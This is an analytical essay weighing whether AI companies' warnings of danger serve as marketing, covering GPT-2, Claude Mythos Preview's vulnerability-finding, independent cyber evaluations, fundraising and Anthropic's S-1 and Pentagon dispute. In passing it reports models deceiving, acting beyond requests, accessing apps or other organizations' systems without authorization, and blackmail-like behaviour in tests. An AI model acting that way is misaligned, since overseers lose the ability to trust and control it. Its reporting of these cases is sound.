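Any step between a warning and a sale can fail. Frightened customers may stay away, as Gioino says airline passengers did, and specialists may think less of a company that sounds alarmist. Outsiders can easily observe press coverage but not sales, because the labs don't publish weekly sales figures to compare with the dates of their warnings.

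### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could often continue coherently for a page. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", listing misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. It gave researchers access to a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review estimated was about 8 percent of the full model's size.

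The warning came with many qualifications. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wasn't sure it was right, and admitted that other laboratories could build the same thing. It also acknowledged that GPT-2 made errors, such as writing about fires burning under water. Journalists called the model too dangerous to release, which OpenAI had not done in the post, and by November they were attributing the judgment to the company, as in The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). OpenAI had made this easy by combining striking samples, a list of abuses and a refusal to publish in one announcement.

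Some researchers immediately suspected a publicity stunt, and Packt Hub collected their posts. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear, exaggerating the novelty of its work, and making it hard to reproduce. Mark Riedl called the announcement a "win-win-win" because the work was good, withholding it made it look better, and OpenAI got to talk about saving the world. Others objected without questioning anyone's motives. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI should have. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company.

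Riedl's version of the chain does not include buyers, and OpenAI had nothing to sell in February 2019. Its GPT-2 announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. Publicity can benefit a company in other ways, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warning influenced the investment.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, a process that Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The scarcity ended before the full release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

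In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it could not know about every threat. Until then the public had only the smaller versions, so this finding doesn't show that the warning about the full model was a false alarm, though people often cite it as proof. A survey by Cornell University researchers is better evidence. On a scale that went up to 10, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91, and that of the version public since August at 6.72. The scores were so close that withholding the full model for the last few months probably prevented very little harm. Misuse was still possible, since another OpenAI partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

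Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, reviewed it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with milder effects than he had expected. He had not foreseen what he considered probably the most disruptive use, people churning out low-grade text to make money. OpenAI had also done too few experiments to support its list. Clark remembered that many people had taken the staged release for "weird marketing for a trinket", which suggests that the first step of the chain failed with specialists, because the warning made them think less of the company. He suspected that the secrecy had made rivals keener to build copies and give them away.

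Clark was by then an executive at Anthropic and had something to lose by admitting that he had misjudged a danger. But he also concluded that governments should be slower to license or restrict AI, which suits an AI company. His account can be checked only against the dates when capable text generators and their abuses appeared, and those dates support it.

The timing test gives weak evidence that OpenAI was sincere. In its charter, from the year before, OpenAI had already predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, so it didn't invent the policy to promote GPT-2. Overall, it seems that OpenAI warned of the right abuses but expected them years too early, and that the most alarming wording came from the press.

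### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Three people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Their history could support either a cynic's view that they had learned to market products by warning of danger or a sympathizer's view that they had believed in the danger for seven years.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic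 was most worried that the model could also turn flaws into working attacks and link them together.

Anthropic limited the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic had learned from GPT-2's release in 2019 to support its warnings with evidence, and it described in detail the flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later let anyone confirm what the company had known in April.

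Unlike GPT-2 in 2019, Claude Mythos Preview had buyers when it was announced. Anthropic announced that once participants' credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Amazon, which has a large investment in Anthropic, listed the model on its cloud service, AWS, the same day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) promoted it as "a fundamentally new model class". Anthropic has also featured the restricted model alongside its existing security tools on a sales page, *Defend at the pace threats now demand*. Both companies were trying to sell the skill that Anthropic was warning about. It is unknown whether the warning itself brought in customers.

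Thomas Germain of the BBC objected that Anthropic had left out the false-positive rate, meaning how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there. David Sacks complained that Anthropic's alarming studies tend to come out at the same time as its products.

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie developed Germain's objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89 percent of the time, but this covered only 198 cases. Researchers testing similar models had found that models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in correct code. Schneier and Lie compared the announcement to a highlight reel. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the cybersecurity section of the model's long technical report contained neither a count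 of flaws nor a false-positive rate.

Schneier and Lie also noted that a security firm, Aisle, had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. This is a real reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, though recognizing a flaw that someone has already described is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Schneier and Lie still saw the decision to hold Mythos back as evidence that Anthropic was serious. The developer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

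Sacks's complaint is harder to evaluate. Companies test a model shortly before releasing it and publish the results at launch, so alarming findings would cluster around launches even if marketing had no influence on the timing. To show manipulation, Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic held a finished study for a launch, or that it published frightening results and withheld reassuring ones.

### Tests by people who don't sell Mythos

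Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had no model to sell, and in April its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called Mythos a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI also found Mythos could not reliably carry out attacks by itself on well-defended networks.

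Within about a month the institute was testing a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both beaten the faster trend.

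These results support Anthropic's warning more than Amazon's advertising. A rival nearly caught up within weeks, which makes "new model class" seem overstated but fits the prediction that such abilities would soon spread. By December, the limit that the institute found in April no longer applied to the best models. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and posted no defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

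A result in cryptography is even more persuasive, because the people who confirmed it had an interest in disputing it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become a US standard. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview and one researcher took 60 hours to find a way to halve its effective key strength, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk, and Anthropic may not have mentioned failed attempts on other targets. But marketing alone would not have persuaded the designers to withdraw their own scheme.

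### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a version of the number Germain had asked for. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated as high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

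Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, and has followed the project since it began. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The model clearly overstates severity, but the claim of "thousands" still holds. By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical. If only half of those ratings were correct, there would still be more than 3,000 serious flaws, not counting any that Anthropic's partners found in their own products.

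Repairs have been much slower. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed. The trade press covered this gap, for example in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

The comparison is partly unfair because most of the 37,966 were candidates that no person had reviewed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and that Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, and they had fixed about 4 percent of those reported, rather than the 0.6 percent that VulnCheck's totals suggest. Later in November, Anthropic raised the number patched to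 629, or about 12 percent (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)). Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches and its ledger listed 202. Either the ledger is out of date or the dashboard overstates the number of patches.

The ledger also covers only open-source software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that it leaves out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner that leaves more of the checking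 to them.

VulnCheck also has an interest here, because it sells help in deciding which flaws matter and benefits if customers believe that most of the flaws AI finds do not. Garrity gave his sources and also wrote that AI tools are "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws, so his figures deserve attention, but with the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

Anthropic warned in April that Mythos could find and exploit dangerous flaws, and claimed that giving defenders early access would make software safer. A low repair rate counts against the claim about early access but does not refute the warning, because attackers can still use a flaw that nobody has repaired. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. This could mean that most were minor, or that maintainers repaired them in time.

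### The attacks of autumn 2026

Anthropic had predicted in April that attackers would soon have similar tools. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

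The increase came within months, whereas most of the abuses on OpenAI's 2019 list came only once models were much better. It was also less dramatic than Anthropic's announcement might have led people to expect. The British agency described attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Many of the attackers didn't need Mythos, because they used cheap open models or bought illicit access to others.

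People can still disagree about whether Anthropic was right to restrict access. If weaker models were enough to cause a wave of attacks, a stronger one in general use might have made it worse. But restricting one model could not stop people who were using others. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

### Labs that sell without warnings

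Several AI companies have promoted their models without warning of danger, which suggests that fear is not the best way to sell AI. In 2023 Meta gave away the weights of its Llama 2 model, the numbers it had learned in training, so that anyone could run and modify it, and argued that openness makes AI safer. The French company Mistral released its first model that September by posting a download link, and told users that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Two months later Elon Musk's company xAI introduced its chatbot, Grok, as a witty assistant that would answer "spicy questions" other systems refuse. Although Musk has warned about AI for many years, he apparently did not think that warnings would help sell Grok.

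These companies show that an AI developer can attract users without frightening anyone. Warnings could still have helped the developers that issued them, because those developers were appealing to different customers. A programmer who wants a free model to modify may dislike restrictions that reassure a bank. Honest companies with weaker models would also have less to warn about.

OpenAI is a closer match for Anthropic. Within days of the Mythos announcement, it too kept a hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public, and Schneier on Security introduced the news with "not to be outdone". OpenAI's decision is what one would expect if restricting models brings good publicity, but also if two laboratories of similar ability had both built models that could break into computers.

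Customers were using Claude Opus 4.7 under ordinary terms that spring, and Anthropic did not declare it too dangerous for the public. This is some evidence that the Mythos warning wasn't just a sales tactic, but not strong evidence, because a company that issued such warnings about every model would soon be ignored. A better test would be a model from Meta or xAI that hacks as well as Mythos. If its developer starts issuing similar warnings, the model's ability is probably the reason. If the developer releases it freely and attacks don't increase, Anthropic's critics will have a stronger case.

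There is little private evidence about Mythos. Anthropic said in April that it had been discussing the model's offensive abilities with US officials, which a publicity campaign would not require. But officials also write the rules for AI companies and buy their products, so Anthropic had commercial reasons for those conversations too.

The restriction kept Anthropic from selling its most capable model to most of its customers for months, though publicity and sales to partners made up for part of the loss. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic less than that to provide, since a company's list prices normally exceed its costs. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it might not have been able to serve many more customers anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether the restriction lost it money overall without seeing its internal accounts.

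### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

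The decision cost OpenAI perhaps six weeks of sales of a better product, at a time when rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, an ability businesses pay for. The loss was limited because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

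This warning is much harder to explain as marketing than the one about Mythos. A company that defends computer networks might want a model that is good at breaking into them, but hardly any customer wants one that lies about its work or uses applications without permission. The news also came out in a newspaper before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes a planned advertising campaign less likely. OpenAI may still have had financial motives, such as hoping to impress regulators or fearing lawsuits over a deceptive product, but those motives depend on the defect being real.

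### Why a true warning can also sell

In June, two months after calling Anthropic's restraint evidence of seriousness, Schneier described Project Glasswing as "a fantastic PR move" and complained that reporters had repeated the company's claims uncritically (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). These judgments could both be right, because the skill that makes Mythos dangerous to a hospital with old software also makes it useful to the people who protect the hospital. An accurate description of that skill will alarm the public and interest buyers, whatever Anthropic intends.

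When a product's danger and benefit come from the same ability, evidence that a warning helped sales doesn't show that the warning was false. Most products that people worry about are different. Cigarette companies, for example, have never been able to attract smokers by explaining how cigarettes cause cancer, because smokers don't want cancer. Vinsel's label "criti-hype" also fits Mythos poorly, since outside tests mostly show that the model works as Anthropic described.

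Such tests also make the company's motive less important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener in April gave Anthropic's account of Mythos a 50 percent chance of being right. Because Anthropic profits from the warning, it might be only 1.5 times as likely to give one if the account is true as if it is false, so the warning would raise the estimate to 60 percent. If success in the British tests is nine times as likely when the account is true, the estimate then rises to about 93 percent. A listener who ignored Anthropic and looked only at the tests would reach 90 percent.

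Outsiders could test much less of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in 2019 than of Anthropic's about Claude Mythos. OpenAI was forecasting what strangers would do with a text generator, which depended on how many would bother, how easy the tool was to use and what they could gain. Anthropic was mainly describing what its model had already done, and other people could run the model, examine the flaws it found and repair them. Anthropic's weakest claims, about how serious the flaws were and how quickly defenders would benefit, were more like OpenAI's. The GPT-2 episode is therefore a good reason to be cautious when a lab predicts how soon a danger will arrive and how bad it will be, but it gives little reason to doubt a lab's account of what a model can do once independent testers have seen the model do it.

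## What AI companies tell donors and investors about catastrophic risk

When OpenAI's founders began looking for money in 2015, they had no product or model to test. Donors and researchers had to rely on the founders' pitch, which included the danger of AI. Many of the founders' private messages became public through Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024 that went to trial in April and May 2026.

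### OpenAI's founding pitch

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get startup-like pay if the project worked. A month later Altman added that safety "should be a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

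In a blog post that February, Altman had already called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, so his private and public statements matched. But Musk had pledged $10 million for AI safety research in January, and anyone who wanted his money had a reason to bring up safety.

OpenAI was less candid with recruits. In January 2016 its founders discussed an essay by Scott Alexander, which argued that giving away powerful AI could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told the others that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The founders were advertising an openness that they expected to withdraw, partly because they took the danger seriously. Recruits could fairly complain, but the exchange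 does not suggest that the founders were inventing a threat.

In November 2015, Musk urged OpenAI's other founders to announce $1 billion in funding, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments the next month. Donors eventually gave the nonprofit about $130 million, including $38 million from Musk.

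AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony at the trial that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. This is a fear about who will control AI, and someone could hold it without expecting AI to escape human control. It also suited a new laboratory competing with Google, since it implied that the world needed another laboratory.

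### A verdict about dates

Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit mission and then profiting from it. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the founders had concluded by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, his own company.

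After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. One of Musk's lawyers said he would appeal. The jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, so no court has ruled on whether its founders misled their donors. Such a ruling would not have settled whether the founders believed what they said about AI's dangers, since people can sincerely fear AI and still break a promise about how they will fund it.

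The private evidence about money looks worse for OpenAI than the verdict does. In notes from 2017 that emerged in the case, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if the founders switched to another corporate form three months later. OpenAI said that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context. Brockman testified that his stake is now worth about $30 billion. This is good evidence that at least one founder had personal wealth in mind while OpenAI was describing itself as a charity. It is not much evidence about catastrophic risk, because the notes that drew attention at the trial were not about that subject.

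### Whether warnings track fundraising

If executives used alarm to raise money, their warnings should cluster before funding rounds. Some of what they told investors is public. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic made a competitive argument, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit arm that they could lose everything, and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. That warning might have either put investors off or excited them.

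The table sets well-known public statements by Altman and Dario Amodei beside the nearest large investment in one of their companies.

| Statement | Tone | Nearest investment | Timing of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sign a one-sentence warning of extinction, May 2023 | Warning | Anthropic raises $450 million | A week after |
| Amodei puts the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10 to 25 percent, October 2023 | Warning | Amazon promises Anthropic up to $4 billion | Weeks after |
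| Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | Hopeful | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion | Nine days before |
| Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Hopeful | Amazon adds $4 billion | Six weeks before |
| Amodei gives a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, September 2025 | Warning | Anthropic raises $13 billion | Two weeks after |
| Amodei's essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Warning | Anthropic raises $30 billion | Under three weeks before |
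| Amodei's video for investors, November 2026 | Hopeful | Anthropic sells shares to the public | Days before |

All three hopeful statements came before the deal closed, and three of the four warnings came after. If the accusation were true, the order would be reversed. An executive who wanted to reassure investors would stay hopeful until the deal closed and speak frankly about the risks afterward.

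Seven statements are too few to establish that, however. Four of them came before an investment, including all three hopeful ones. Chance alone would produce that pattern in 4 of 35 possible arrangements, or about 11 percent of the time. The result also depends on which statements are included. In January 2023, shortly before Microsoft announced an investment reported at $10 billion, Altman said the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Adding that warning raises that probability to 18 percent.

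The companies also raise money so often that almost any remark falls close to a deal. Anthropic has announced new funding about every four months since 2023, so a randomly chosen day is usually within two months of an announcement. Investors negotiate for weeks or months before a company announces a round, so *The Intelligence Age* probably appeared after most of OpenAI's new backers had decided to invest. A proper test would need every public statement by both men, readers to rate the tone without knowing the dates, and the dates when investors committed.

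*Machines of Loving Grace* fits the cynical view that AI companies raise money by promoting hope better than the view that they raise it by promoting fear. Amodei published the essay while Anthropic was reportedly seeking funding, and most of it describes cures and prosperity. But he had been thinking about both the benefits and the dangers of AI for years, and an executive worried about those dangers could have written the same essay when the company wasn't raising money.

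Critics have also compared valuations with what companies promise to do. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. The original version implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet its own standards, but it also allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The essay points out that each loosening happened at a higher valuation. But Anthropic's valuation has risen at nearly every funding round, so the same would have been true if it had tightened the policy. The clause allowing revisions is better evidence, because it shows that Anthropic made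 its promise depend on its competitors from the start.

### Catastrophe in Anthropic's S-1

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially on June 1, 2026 and published its filing on October 26. The S-1 is a legal document addressed to people deciding whether to buy shares, unlike an essay or an interview.

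Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of the company's identity on its cover. It describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The cover then directs readers to the risk factors, which begin on page 26.

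In the introduction to its SEC filing, Anthropic writes that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and greatly increase economic growth, if people manage it well. The company also says it believes abundant AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialization or electricity did, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Anthropic states the benefits of AI as its own belief but presents catastrophic risk as a concern that people have raised. Its key sentence on catastrophe begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and goes on to say that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. The sentence gives no probability, although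 Amodei has given one in public several times.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

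Madison Mills of Axios had nearly the opposite impression. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls the filing an unusually candid warning and Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. Mills compares the filing with what other companies tell investors, while Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. By either standard, Anthropic gave investors a milder account of extinction than Evan Hubinger gave the public in September.

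Mowshowitz's reading is less persuasive about dangers short of extinction. Anthropic states directly that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people who want to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that its models have shown behavior resembling blackmail. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further passage on insurance, in which Anthropic warns that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

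Axios counted about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length is a poor measure of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, though nobody expects its computers to cause a catastrophe. Many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary business problems, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments that customers' spending may not cover. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company still says little about risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

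An investor could see recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, as both the reason to invest in Anthropic and the main risk. According to Mowshowitz, it is Anthropic's central business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic calls for industry-wide standards on recursive self-improvement so that AI's abilities do not outrun the methods for controlling them. It also admits that its models may advance faster than its safety measures.

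### Why lawyers list risks

An S-1 is weak evidence of what executives believe, because legal pressures shape what it says. US rules require a company to describe the main factors that make its shares risky. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if an S-1 leaves out an important fact. Judges are also more forgiving of an optimistic forecast when specific warnings accompany it. Lawyers therefore have much more reason to add a risk than to remove one. Courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility, which helps explain why Anthropic reported actual incidents.

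Amodei and Hubinger had both given public estimates above 10 percent or close to it before the filing came out. If Anthropic had left extinction out of the filing and its shares had later collapsed after an AI accident, anyone suing the company could have used those estimates. Competent lawyers would have included the sentence whether or not the danger was real or the executives believed in it. The sentence was about equally likely to appear if the danger was real as if it was not, which makes the ratio from the earlier worked example close to one, so it should barely change a reader's estimate of the danger.

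The mild wording is equally hard to interpret. Before the filing appeared, the website The State of AI pointed out that risk factors exist to warn investors that they could lose money, and predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would translate catastrophe into regulation, liability and reputational damage. The lawyers did some of this but kept the word "existential". The mild wording could reflect this legal habit, a wish to reassure buyers, or an honest view that the worst outcomes are unlikely. Mowshowitz may be right that Anthropic played down the danger, but its lawyers could have produced the same text without anyone intending to do so.

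Executives have more freedom in a roadshow, a company's presentations to investors before a share sale. In Anthropic's roadshow video, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles". He also said that the company must manage the risks carefully while running a viable business, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The most quoted line was about hope, even though the video was the obvious place to use fear if he thought it attracted investors.

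The warnings of "existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's prospectus didn't scare off investors. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Buyers had seen the warnings, the growth figures and the video together, so we can't tell from the price which of them mattered.

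### What the Pentagon dispute cost

Anthropic also told investors in its IPO filing that its opinions could hurt its business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, describes a passage about criticism from "influential political figures". Anthropic says the possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. It does not name President Donald Trump, who had mocked Amodei online in September. The company says it expects to keep speaking about AI policy.

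*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes another admission from the filing, that the rules Anthropic advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Lansing also thinks that talking loudly about danger is good public relations because it makes the company look trustworthy. The filing can't show which effect is larger, because risk factors cover only what might go wrong. They would leave out any business that Anthropic's safety reputation brings in, however large.

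Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is a better test, because the threat was explicit and the company had to choose. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred customers from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

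Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a product on national security grounds. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The direct loss was small for Anthropic. Its main Pentagon contract, from July 2025, was worth at most $200 million, about 1 percent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The indirect loss could have been much larger, because military contractors and other cautious customers might also have dropped Claude. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cut the year's revenue by billions of dollars, but he was supporting a lawsuit and had reason to choose a high figure. Revenue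 still grew 45 percent in the third quarter, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

Anthropic gained publicity as well. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US ranking of free apps within days of the company's refusal. OpenAI, which had quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon, faced calls for a boycott. Most people who download a free app never pay for it, so the ranking doesn't measure revenue. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the company gained more than it lost.

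Anthropic's sincerity is better judged by what it expected on February 26 than by how things turned out. It knew that it could lose the contract and that the government was threatening worse, and it could not have counted on a surge of downloads. The refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will risk money for some of its stated limits. It is less direct evidence that the company's warnings of catastrophe are sincere, because the dispute was about weapons and surveillance, and an executive could oppose both without believing that AI might escape human control.

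The litigation has lasted longer than the 180 days. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under a 2018 procurement law, finding "ample support" for the claim that Claude posed a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

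If the California judge was right about retaliation, the case is also an example of attempted suppression. The attempt did not silence Anthropic, which had billions of dollars and a large legal team, but a smaller supplier that watched the dispute might decide to keep its reservations to itself.

### Whether talk of risk raised AI investment

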